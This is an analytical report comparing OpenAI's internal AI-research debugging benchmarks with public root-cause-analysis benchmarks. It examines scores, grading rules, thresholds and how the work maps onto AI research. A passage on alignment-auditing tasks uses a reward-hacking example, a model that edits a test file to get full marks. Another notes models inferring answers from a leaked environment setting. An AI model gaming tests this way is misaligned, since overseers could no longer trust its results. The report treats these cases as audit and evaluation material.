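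Repeated attempts also help show whether a problem is solvable, but it takes many of them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail six attempts in a row about 74% of the time, so six failures are very weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. The same model will fail all of 64 attempts, the number o3 had on SWE-bench Verified, only about 4% of the time. The wrong answers are also worth reading, because if most of them name the same cause and it isn't the one in the answer key, the key may be wrong.

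Reading what models did has exposed faults in other OpenAI tests. In one, described in the Astra card, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Transcripts showed that some versions of the model had worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. The card also describes a grading fault of a kind that could easily affect OPQA. In SEC-bench Pro, models look for security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript, and the public grader tries to trace each reported flaw to the source files responsible. The grader was not accurate enough at finding root causes, which capped the scores. OpenAI replaced it with a second agent, which reads the first agent's work and checks whether repairing the suspected files stops the attack.

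## Why do models score far higher on OpenAI's other debugging test?

When OpenAI dropped OPQA in July 2026, it kept a second test made from its own past problems, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation (the Debugging Evaluation). Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on it, compared with earlier OPQA scores of under 10%. More than half of that difference comes from switching tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, includes results from both tests. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on the Debugging Evaluation and no more than 5.8% on OPQA. Switching tests therefore accounts for at least 44 percentage points of the difference, and the progress from GPT-5.5 to Astra for about 28.

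### Forty-one bugs and six audits

OpenAI built the Debugging Evaluation from 41 real bugs in its internal research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The model has to "find and resolve" each bug, but OpenAI does not say whether it must submit working code or only describe the fix. OpenAI also does not list the files and tools the model gets, though its comments on later results mention searching large codebases and inspecting experiments.

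Six of the tasks, which OpenAI calls alignment auditing, come from real experiments in which OpenAI found that a model was misbehaving or that a training environment was bad. (A training environment is a set of tasks with an automatic scorer, from which a model learns by trial and error.) The model under test has to rediscover the problem without being told what to look for. Suppose a coding environment gives full marks to a model that edits the test file instead of fixing the program. An auditor who knew to look for edited test files would find this quickly, but without that hint, the auditor would have to read records of the training run and notice something odd. Hugging Face's engineers had a symptom to start from, the low evaluation scores.

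The cards do not make clear whether these six tasks are among the 41. OpenAI says that the test "also includes" them, so the total could be 41 or 47. Astra's score of 78.05% probably covers 41 tasks, because 32/41 rounds to that figure. With 47 tasks and one attempt at each, the nearest possible scores are 76.6% and 78.7%. Averaging over repeated attempts would give 78.05% only if OpenAI made at least 19 attempts at each task. If the score does cover 41 tasks, the six audits are either among them or left out of the score.

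If the six audits are among the 41, Astra could have solved anywhere from 26 of the 35 ordinary bugs (74%), if it passed every audit, to 32 (91%), if it failed them all.

### The scores from April to September 2026

The July scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of three models. Sol was the flagship, Terra cost half as much per token, and Luna a fifth as much.

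| Model | Score on the Debugging Evaluation | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | not significantly lower than GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% (median) | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, as reported again | 50% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.8% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
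| GPT-6 Astra | 78.05% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | slightly lower than their predecessors | OpenAI, September 2026 |

The rise of about 11 bugs from GPT-5.5 to Astra is almost certainly real. If, for example, Astra solved 16 bugs that GPT-5.5 failed and failed five that GPT-5.5 solved, the chance of a split at least that lopsided between two equally good models would be less than 3%.

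The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is less certain. Sol solved 28 bugs (68.3%) and Astra solved 32. Even if Astra solved all the bugs that Sol did and four more, the difference could be chance. When two equally good models differ on four bugs, one of them solves all four one time in eight. If the 41 tasks are a sample of OpenAI's research bugs, 32 successes are compatible with a true solve rate from 62% to 89%, by the exact method used for the OPQA intervals.

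Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out 19 days after Astra and scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced, although OpenAI's text does not give the size of the drop. The table stops before the releases of GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) and the GPT-6.2 models (November).

### Did the scoring change?

OpenAI describes the 41 bugs in the same words in its April, July and September cards but presents the results differently. In April it gave a median. In July it replaced the card's single scores with curves of performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. In September it gave one figure for Astra, to two decimal places.

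Higher reasoning effort probably doesn't explain the rise in scores between April and July. In an August update on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that it runs capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound. If GPT-5.5's April score came from a lower setting, part of the later rise would reflect more thinking time and not a better model. But OpenAI reported GPT-5.5 again in July, alongside the new models, and its score had hardly moved. There is no similar check on the step to Astra, because the text of the September card gives no new figure for an older model.

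None of the three cards contains a grading rule for the main score, and the figures do not look like simple counts of solved bugs. If OpenAI ran the whole test several times and marked each bug as solved or unsolved, the median would be a whole number of bugs or halfway between two whole numbers. No such number gives 50.5%, whether the test has 41 tasks or 47. Terra's 67.8% would be 27.8 bugs out of 41, and Luna's 50.8% would be 20.8. OpenAI must be averaging several attempts, giving partial credit, or summarising the results in some other way. "Median" might refer to the middle bug instead of the middle run. The simplest reading of Astra's score is 32 solved bugs, but OpenAI has not published that count.

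### The indicative threshold

OpenAI places Astra's 78.05% below its "indicative threshold" for High capability in self-improvement, but it does not publish the threshold. If the score is the share of bugs solved, Astra solved 32 of 41, and a model would need to solve at least 33, or 80.5%, to reach the threshold.

OpenAI says more about how it set thresholds for some of the biology tests in the same card. In one test, a model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI publishes the threshold and says it set it using an empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For debugging, readers can't tell whether the threshold comes from engineers' scores, a survey or an internal judgment.

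A 90% threshold leaves little room for faulty problems. If five of the 41 bugs were unsolvable under test conditions, even a perfect model would score only 87.8%. To look for such faults, it makes sense to start with the nine bugs Astra failed to solve. If four of them were unsolvable, Astra would have solved 32 of the 37 sound problems, or 86.5%, and those four failures would not reflect its ability.

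The card is also inconsistent about Astra's debugging result. An appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September says the result is below the Critical threshold, not that it is below High, the next level down. Both statements can be true, but "below High" is more informative, and "Critical" may be a slip.

thezvi reports that OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. It is the first externally released OpenAI model to do so, and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The threshold covers self-improvement as a whole, so this result does not show where the debugging threshold is.

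### What the time-horizon chart shows

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also groups the debugging tasks by how long they would have taken a person and plots average performance for each length. GPT-5.5 becomes less reliable as the tasks get longer.

The lengths are "very rough estimates" of how long an experienced researcher would originally have needed. Errors in these estimates would probably make the decline look gentler than it is. If a bug listed as taking one hour really took ten, a failure on it would lower the score for short problems. Unlike a METR time horizon, the chart does not summarize performance as a single task length.

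The chart uses a generous definition of success. A model passes if it gives any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. An answer that pointed to SmolLM3's weight initialization without naming the shared random seed would probably pass. This is a sensible way to judge an expert's assistant, but it is less suitable for judging whether a model can do the job alone, because after a partial answer someone else still has to finish the diagnosis.

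A model might also name five possible causes, only one of which is right. Whether that answer unblocks the user depends on how long each cause takes to check, which could be a few minutes of reading code or a day on a large cluster. OpenAI does not say how it grades such answers.

Even though the rule gives credit for partial help, GPT-5.5 was less likely to earn it on the longest problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports lower success on longer tasks in everyday research work. It estimates that by October the company's agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

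### Comparing the two tests

The table compares OPQA with the Debugging Evaluation, using OpenAI's descriptions in the GPT-5.5 card. The row on solvability also uses the later cards.

| Feature | OPQA | Debugging Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 research and engineering bottlenecks | 41 bugs in research experiments, with 6 audits among them or in addition |
| Length | more than a day for a team | hours to days for experienced researchers |
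| How OpenAI chose them | each delayed a major project by at least a day | no further rule published |
| What the model must do | diagnose and explain | find and resolve |
| Credit for partial answers | no rule published | counts as a pass in the time-horizon chart; unknown for the main score |
| Solvability | some problems unsolvable | no faults reported |
| GPT-5.5's score | at most 5.8% (1.7% secondhand) | 50.5% |

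The gap in GPT-5.5's scores is too large to be due to chance, so it must come from differences between the tests. On one test, even a score of 5%, or one success in 20 single attempts, is compatible with a true solve rate of at most about 25%. On the other, a score of about 21 in 41 is compatible with a true rate of at least about 35%.

**Length.** OPQA has only problems that took a team more than a day, whereas the Debugging Evaluation also has bugs that took one researcher a few hours. GPT-5.5 does worse on longer bugs, so it should do worse on OPQA. How much worse depends on how quickly its success rate falls. Suppose its chance of solving a problem that takes t hours of skilled work is

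1 / (1 + t/8).

This gives a success rate of 80% at two hours, 50% at eight and 20% at 32. A typical OPQA problem would have to take about 130 hours, or three weeks of one engineer's work, to bring the score down to 5.8%. If the success rate falls faster, as 1/(1 + (t/8)²), 32 hours would be enough. The secondhand score of 1.7% would require about 460 hours on the gentler curve and 61 on the steeper one. Length alone could explain the whole gap if the curve is steep, but OpenAI hasn't published the working hours for OPQA or the data needed to fit the curve.

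**How the cases were chosen.** OPQA's one-day minimum also favours problems with misleading clues, and a model that reads the same logs may be misled in the same way. OpenAI's teams could probably use the company's own models on these problems. If they did, problems that a model could easily solve would rarely have lasted long enough to qualify. This would affect the Debugging Evaluation less, since bugs that took only a few hours could still be included.

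The two tests also cover different kinds of problems. All 41 debugging cases come from research experiments, and the ordinary ones are known to be bugs. OPQA also includes engineering bottlenecks, where finding the cause may mean checking the hardware, storage system and data as well as the code, as it did for SmolLM3. If the Debugging Evaluation's prompt states that there is a bug, the model can skip part of that search. OpenAI has not published the prompts for either test.

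If the main debugging test gives credit for partial explanations and OPQA requires the exact cause, answers of the same quality would score much higher on the main debugging test. OpenAI states the generous pass rule only for the time-horizon chart, and describes it there as a binary threshold. This wording suggests that the main score is not simply pass or fail, but it does not show how much credit a half-right answer gets. Another difference could favor OPQA scores instead, because a model that explains a bug correctly but cannot repair it would pass OPQA and might fail a test that requires it to resolve the bug.

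**Solvability.** Some OPQA problems could not be solved from the files in the container, whereas Astra's score indicates that most of the debugging problems can. If Astra really solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems, at most nine are unsolvable. OPQA scores are too low to set a similar limit. Even if a model solved one problem in twelve, that would not show how many of the others could be solved from their files.

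### Why the gap cannot be divided up

The published figures show the gap but not how much each possible cause contributes to it. If half of OPQA's problems were unsolvable, its grader rejected half of the answers that the other test would accept, and the problems' greater length halved the success rate again, GPT-5.5's 50.5% would fall to 25.3%, then 12.6%, then 6.3%, close to the 5.8% limit. But if nearly all of OPQA's problems are solvable and both tests grade equally strictly, longer and more misleading problems could explain the whole gap by making success eight or nine times less likely.

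If the first account is right, half of the fall in the success rate on solvable problems comes from stricter grading, so GPT-5.5 would often have helped an engineer. If the second is right, the model would have been almost useless on the problems that held up major projects for more than a day.

Unsolvable problems are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. If GPT-5.5 solved half of OPQA's solvable problems, as it did with the debugging tasks, a score of 5.8% would mean that only two or three of the 20 were solvable. The secondhand score of 1.7% would be too low for even one solvable problem, because a model with an even chance of solving one problem and no chance on the other 19 would score 2.5% on average.

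OpenAI could narrow down the explanations without testing another model. If it kept GPT-5.5's answers to OPQA, it could regrade them using the rule from the time-horizon chart and leave out the unsolvable problems. It could also report GPT-5.5's score on the debugging tasks that took more than a day. If the model solved 30% of those tasks but almost none of the solvable OPQA problems under the same grading rule, task length would explain only part of the gap. If it did equally badly on both, task length would be the most likely explanation.

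Later models can't be compared on both tests, because OpenAI stopped reporting OPQA scores before GPT-5.6 and Astra came out. Astra's 78.05% on the other debugging test, compared with GPT-5.5's 50.5%, shows that Astra is much better at finding bugs in research experiments. It is unknown whether Astra would also find the causes of the solvable OPQA problems. Its high score doesn't imply a similar score on OPQA, since GPT-5.5 scored far lower on OPQA than on the other test.

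## What do tests outside OpenAI show about finding causes from code and logs?

Models do much better on recent public tests of diagnosis than they did on OPQA, often finding the cause in more than half of cases. But their scores fall steeply when no evidence points to the faulty code, and engineers who have already lost a day to a bottleneck probably lack such evidence.

The public tests have a big advantage over OpenAI's because their makers publish the grading rules, and usually the problems too, so outsiders can see what a score means.

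### Five tests

The oldest of the five is Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025). It tests root cause analysis (RCA) on 335 failures from three business software systems, with over 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces (records of how individual requests passed through a system). According to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), the model has to give the time, component and reason for each failure. It gets a point only if everything matches. In January 2025 the best result was 11.34%, or 38 cases. LLM Stats' results page, *OpenRCA*, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. The page lists no other models, so this may not be the record, but according to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

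Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests models on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each incident, the model gets a snapshot of the alerts, logs, metrics and connections between services. It searches the snapshot with ordinary commands and lists the parts of the system it identifies as causes. In one task, users can't reach a service because a network rule blocks all its ports. The best score at the launch in May 2026 was 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' live results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

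In a third test, the agent has to find the faulty code itself. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines at once. The agent gets the bug report, any logs or error traces that came with it, and the code from before the fix. Three people independently marked the faulty blocks of code for each bug and then agreed on a final answer. The typical block is only four lines long.

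The other two tests are closer to AI research. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 real silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run finished language models for users. One of these errors cut a model's accuracy on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations, so at least that one would easily have met OpenAI's one-day rule. The agent gets the bug report, the code, the model and a script that reproduces the error.

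In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in 22 working machine-learning projects written for past data-science competitions. They kept a set of changes only if it crashed the program or clearly lowered its score. The model under test gets the whole project and a GPU, and must repair the bugs, not just explain them.

| Test and source | Cases | What counts as success | Earlier or weaker model | Best recent score |
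|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, Microsoft and LLM Stats | 335 failures | time, component and reason all match | 11.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6), possibly not the record |
| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis | 59 incidents | every root cause named; wrong extras lower the score | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| DistDebug-Bench, Jiang and colleagues | 120 bugs | share of faulty code blocks found | 42.1% (o4-mini) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
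| Silent errors, Gu and colleagues | 17 errors | right component among three guesses | none given | 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a specialised system) |
| BuggyMLE with one bug, Wu and colleagues | 22 projects | bug repaired and performance restored | 27.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| BuggyMLE with ten bugs, Wu and colleagues | 22 projects | all ten repaired and performance restored | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 31.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

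### The grading rule changes the score

These percentages measure different things. On ITBench-AA, a model that misses any of the true causes scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are right. For an outage with two causes, a model that names both and adds one symptom scores 2/3, while a model that names only one cause scores zero. This scoring discourages long lists of suspects. OpenAI's published rules for its own tests do not address such lists.

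The main score on DistDebug-Bench has no such penalty. Astra names an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, and only 46.0% of them are faulty. It finds 86.1% of the faulty files but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks within them. Finding the file but not the block is like blaming tensor parallelism for the SmolLM3 bug without naming the shared random seed.

Strict grading can also reject good answers. Jiang and colleagues had reviewers reread 20 of GPT-5.4's zero-scoring diagnoses without seeing the scores. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but the other four explained the failure correctly and only placed its cause at a different point in the code. OPQA requires an explanation but not a location, so those four might have passed there.

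An agent may also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to OpenRCA, checks whether the agent can trace the path from the cause to the symptom. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents correctly identified a faulty service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. If every verified path led to a correct service, about one in five right answers lacked a verified path. *DataTrace* cites a similar result for code repair, where between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, took a chaotic or unchecked route to the fix.

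Even a correct diagnosis is much less useful to a laboratory without supporting evidence. Someone has to decide whether to stop a training run based on the diagnosis, and without the evidence they would have to repeat much of the investigation.

### Newer models do better, including those that slipped on OPQA

Jiang and colleagues tested four models that OpenAI had also run on OPQA. GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5% of the faulty blocks, GPT-5.3-Codex 63.2%, GPT-5.4 66.6% and GPT-5.5 70.0%. In the same order, the models' OPQA scores fell from 8.33% to 1.7%, though the 1.7% figure is secondhand.

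The gains from one model to the next on the public test are small, and the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 overlap slightly. But all four models were tested on the same 120 bugs, with three attempts at each, which makes the comparison more reliable than one based on OPQA's 20 problems. The fall in OPQA scores is therefore more likely to be noise, or a peculiarity of those 20 problems, than a real loss of diagnostic skill.

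Astra is only 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on DistDebug-Bench, compared with about 28 points on OpenAI's Debugging Evaluation. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum effort. Astra used about 130,000 tokens per attempt, little more than a quarter of GPT-5.5's 474,000. Astra might gain more than GPT-5.5 from a higher setting, but nobody has published that comparison.

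Progress on planted machine-learning bugs has been faster. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in February, June and September 2026. The models repaired a single bug in 6, 14 and 20 of the 22 projects, respectively. With ten bugs per project, Sonnet 5.5 repaired all ten in seven projects, and the two earlier models did so in none.

### How agents go wrong

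Agents depend heavily on the information in the bug report. When a DistDebug-Bench report names a faulty function but includes no usable error trace, Astra finds 94.8% of the faulty blocks. When the report has no trace and names none of the faulty code, as with 42 of the 120 bugs, Astra finds 65.6%. Seven other bugs are harder still, because the program crashes in one component when the fault is in another, and the report doesn't name the faulty code. On those seven, 12 of the 17 combinations of model and agent software found less than 40% of the faulty blocks.

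When a bug report is vague, the agent has to choose where to search, and it can choose a place that doesn't contain the fault. The report for one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of machines, repeatedly mentioned "quorum", the group's voting procedure. The fault was in the main server directory, but agents often went straight to the quorum subdirectory. Their searches there could not find the right file, so they gave a coherent explanation that blamed the wrong one.

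In another ZooKeeper case, the successful and the failed attempts read the same log early on. The successful ones searched it for the word "Exception" and found the decisive error. The failed ones looked at particular line numbers or searched for messages about leader elections. They found only temporary errors and missed the decisive one.

Jiang and colleagues call the general problem "tunnel vision", meaning that an agent settles on a plausible explanation early and rarely abandons it. They examined 124 attempts in which the agent opened at least two source files. In 98 of these, the agent's final diagnosis placed the cause in one of the first two files it opened, and 71 of those attempts succeeded. In the other 26, the agent placed the cause elsewhere, and only nine succeeded.

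Those numbers support the claim less strongly than they may seem to. An agent that starts in the right place has no reason to look elsewhere, so the 71 successes are not evidence of tunnel vision. The 44 failures are more informative, since the agent stayed with an early file in 27 of them, but in the other 17 it moved on and still got the answer wrong. The sample also leans towards older models. Of the 124 attempts, 103 used the agent software OpenCode, which the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

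An agent can also blame the code that raised an error without looking for the earlier fault that made the error possible. Agents often did this with a bug from Ray, a system for distributed computing. On ITBench-AA, some models lose points for the opposite mistake. They keep investigating and add background conditions or side effects to their list of causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per task on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found no general benefit from longer investigations.

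When a project has several bugs, agents tend to stop once the results look right. Claude Opus 5.5 repairs a single planted bug in 95.5% of the projects. If it fixed each of five bugs independently at that rate, it would fix all five in about 79% of the projects, but it does so in only 31.8%. With ten bugs, it restores performance to 92.2% of the original on average but fixes all ten in only three of the 22 projects. Some bugs have little effect once the worst ones are fixed. In a training run, however, a fault that does little harm at first could matter a great deal after a trillion tokens.

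The hardest planted bugs don't change the validation score, which the agent can see while it works, but they make its predictions on hidden data worse. Wu and colleagues reserve the term "silent bugs" for these, rather than applying it to every bug that raises no error. In one example, a labelling mistake left the validation score at 0.953 while the score on hidden data fell to 0.017. Every model they compared on both kinds of bug repaired fewer silent bugs than visible ones.

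Agents don't always test their explanations, even when they can. Jiang and colleagues saw agents try to reproduce an entire incident, fail and give up, when a small check of one function would have been enough. A wrong diagnosis can then mislead whoever acts on it. In a trial on six bugs, the researchers gave diagnoses to a second agent and asked it to repair the code. It edited the right code in 50.0% of attempts when given a good diagnosis, 11.1% when given none, and 0% when given a poor one. Six bugs is a very small sample, but a confident wrong diagnosis could plausibly be worse than none.

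Stronger models still make these mistakes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted their failures into 12 types. The most common types appeared in both stronger and weaker models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and identified 16 types of reasoning failure.

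### Tools and experiments help

The specialised system built by Gu and colleagues reaches 80% on silent errors with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. It does so by comparing the faulty program with a trusted one that runs the same language model. An agent first works out which components of the two programs correspond, then writes code to put their outputs into the same form. For each component, the system calculates

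R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε),

where X_T is the suspect program's output, X_R is the trusted program's output at the same low numerical precision, Y_R is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bottom of the fraction measures ordinary rounding error. A ratio near 1 therefore means that the suspect program is no further off than rounding would explain.

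The system then looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high, because every later component inherits the bad numbers. In the tests, 99% of the sound components had ratios below about 1.4, while the faulty ones had ratios from about 3 to more than 1,000. This addresses the main difficulty in cases like ByteDance's race condition, where a small error had spread before anyone could see it.

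Two general coding agents did worse with the same model and no such procedure. Gu and colleagues report that their system beat one by 28% and the other by 34%. The general agents therefore scored 52% and 46% if those figures are percentage points, or about 60% each if they are relative gains. Either way, a good part of the 80% comes from the comparison method rather than the model's unaided skill.

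Amazon got similar results from using agents in its own training work. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, a training run on eight machines ran out of memory almost at once. The agent found that each GPU in the last stage had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes in a single request. It reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, found the operation responsible in the code, and derived a formula for the memory that operation needed. The formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

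OPQA apparently gave the model no GPU for new experiments. This may explain some of the difference between scores on OPQA and scores on tests that let agents run experiments.

Wen and colleagues report that their system found the cause of all 61 problems it detected. This is not a solve rate, because they counted each root cause in each framework as one problem, so the count would leave out any failure that nobody could explain. A human reviewer also approved the agent's plans and confirmed each finding.

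### From public code to a laboratory's own

Tunnel vision and badly chosen log searches should also occur when an agent works on private code, because neither depends on the code being public. The percentage scores are less likely to carry over, for several reasons, most of which make public tests easier.

One is the model's familiarity with the programs. Jiang and colleagues withheld the code and gave a model 66 bug reports, none of which named the faulty files or functions. It still identified 21.1% of the faulty functions, nearly half the 46.7% it identified when it had the code. Some of this may be good guesswork, but the programs are famous and the model had probably seen them in training. Familiarity would help less with a laboratory's private training code, unless the laboratory had trained the model on it.

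Tests built from public bugs can also expose the solutions to the model. In an early version of the test, GPT-5.4's work contained the bug's original identifier in 102 of 360 attempts. After Jiang and colleagues removed later changes from the code's history, the identifier appeared in only four. They also discarded and reran the attempts their filter caught.

Public tests favour problems that are easy to turn into test cases. Gu and colleagues started with 36 suitable errors from their survey and dropped 24 because they needed special hardware, very large models, unsupported features, old software or unusual conditions. But a leading AI laboratory works with large models and new hardware. Jiang and colleagues checked that each bug in DistDebug-Bench could be diagnosed from its report. This makes it a fairer test than OPQA, which includes unsolvable problems, but a real bottleneck may not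 be diagnosable from the information available.

A machine-learning expert judged 27 of 30 planted bugs from BuggyMLE to be plausible in real projects. But the bugs that a judge model rated most realistic were the ones that models repaired least often, so models would probably score lower on a set of only realistic bugs.

Wu and colleagues also find that the size and spread of the repair best predict how hard a coding benchmark is. This measure suits tests in which the model has to write the repair, but it is a poor guide to how hard bottlenecks like the SmolLM3 seed bug are to solve, because that bug needed only a tiny code change.

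A model's rank on a public test may not hold for a particular laboratory. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined 11 subsystems from OpenRCA and two other benchmark families. As the title indicates, the method with the best combined score is not always the best one for a particular system. A laboratory would have to test models on its own training failures to know which one to trust with them.

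## How representative are these problems of AI research work?

Finding the cause of a failure is only part of an AI researcher's job. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, write code, watch runs, interpret results and decide what to do next. OPQA tests only diagnosis. The Debugging Evaluation also tests repair, and in its six audits the model has to notice that something is wrong as well.

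We can generalize from these scores to AI research as a whole only if much of the work is diagnosis, or if models that are good at diagnosis are also good at the rest. The evidence on how researchers spend their time is impressionistic. On the other skills, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents could do the engineering for two research projects but did not change course when the research was going badly.

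### The parts of the job

While developing SmolLM3, Hugging Face's engineers decided what kind of model to build, compared designs in trial runs, assembled the training code and watched the loss and throughput. They also diagnosed the seed bug and decided to restart training. A test question based on the seed bug would begin after the engineers noticed the low scores and end before they decided to restart.

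In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work and which parts AI might take over. The table sorts their answers by part of the job. It leaves out communication and studying other people's work, which Owen treats as separate areas.

| Part of the work | Time it takes | How easily AI could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | relatively little | harder |
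| Designing experiments | relatively little | unclear |
| Writing code | often a lot | easier for prototypes, unclear for performance work |
| Running and watching experiments | a lot for monitoring | easier for monitoring, unclear for organising large runs |
| Diagnosing failures | a lot | easier |
| Interpreting results | no estimate | harder |
| Deciding what to do next | relatively little | unclear for priorities, harder for overall direction |

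The row on diagnosis is too simple, because Owen divides diagnosis among three kinds of work. Finding the cause of an error is part of debugging, which is easier to automate because even simple fixes are useful and a researcher can check them. Investigating network and hardware problems is part of organising large runs, and the prospects for automating that are unclear. Working out why a system behaves as it does is part of analysing results, which is one of the hardest kinds of work to automate.

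An engineer often can't tell at the start which kind of problem they're facing. SmolLM3's slowdown looked like a hardware fault until the team ruled that out, and the seed bug was first noticed as a disappointing result. OPQA's 20 problems could include all three kinds, so a single score may combine work that Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over at very different times.

### How researchers' time divides

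Summarizing its interviews, Epoch AI says that researchers spend relatively little of a project creating hypotheses and planning research, and more of it coding and debugging. Engineering remains central even for senior researchers, who also plan and manage. This fits the idea that diagnosis is a large part of the job, but the evidence is eight people's descriptions of their work. Owen suggests measuring the time spent on each task as a next step.

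The interviews are also two years old, and agents now do much more of the coding. Two of the eight interviewees predicted that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description. By their own accounts of how they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could already write and run experiments this way. This has probably changed how researchers divide their time, but it's hard to say whether diagnosis now takes a larger or smaller share. Agents fix many easy bugs themselves, but someone still has to find the faults in the code they write.

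A newer list of tasks is more detailed but gives no hours either. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy, divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers monitoring runs, keeping large clusters healthy and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI rates how far it thinks current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, and calls these ratings quite subjective.

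Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. A list of a researcher's tasks can show which parts of the job a benchmark covers, but counting tasks doesn't show how much working time they take, since one may take five minutes a week and another two days.

Records of training failures aren't enough to work out what share of staff time such failures take up. Wen and colleagues report that diagnosing an escalated failure on one production platform took 34.7 hours on average. To calculate the share, we would also need to know how many failures there were, how many people worked on each, and what everyone else was doing.

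Long bottlenecks could take up a large or a small share of debugging time. Suppose a team spends one hour on each of 100 bugs and 40 hours on each of two bottlenecks. The bottlenecks are 2% of the problems but take 80 of the 180 hours, or 44%. If the team instead had a single ten-hour bottleneck, that bottleneck would take 9% of the time. OPQA scores would be equally low in both cases, because the test contains only bottlenecks.

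Working hours also can understate the delay a bug causes. If a bug spoils a three-day run, the researcher may lose only an hour of work, but the result arrives three days late. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists limited computing power and the time experiments take among the possible bottlenecks, and eliminating subtle bugs among the possible gains.

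### The case for debugging as an early sign

OpenAI calls debugging a possible "early bellwether" because it often takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure, so models should improve at it before they improve at the rest of research. An agent that can read files and run commands already has most of what it needs for debugging.

Researchers expected much the same order. All eight of Owen's interviewees said that automation over the next five years would focus on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen also showed them a sample test in which an agent must debug CUDA code, which runs on NVIDIA's GPUs. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to automate similar tasks would significantly speed up AI research. The sceptics objected that the sample was simple, with a clear error that was easy to reproduce. Interviewees stressed the need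 for errors from real work, which OpenAI's two tests use.

A hard diagnosis also resembles a small research project. To find the seed bug, Hugging Face's engineers had to form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it and interpret the result. A model that could do the same would show some skill at other parts of research. OPQA probably tests these skills less, since the model apparently has no GPU for experiments.

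So far, the order of progress only partly supports OpenAI's argument. Monorepo-Bench, which tests changes to OpenAI's own code, was already close to saturation in July 2026, when the best score on the Debugging Evaluation was 68.3%. Debugging therefore lagged behind writing code, though it may still be ahead of open-ended research. This comparison is rough, because the order in which models master two tests depends on how hard their makers made them. A version of Monorepo-Bench with only the most difficult changes would have taken longer to saturate.

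OpenAI also does not say how early the warning would be. Astra's 78% on the Debugging Evaluation might come a few months or many years before AI systems can do the rest of the job.

### What day-long bottlenecks leave out

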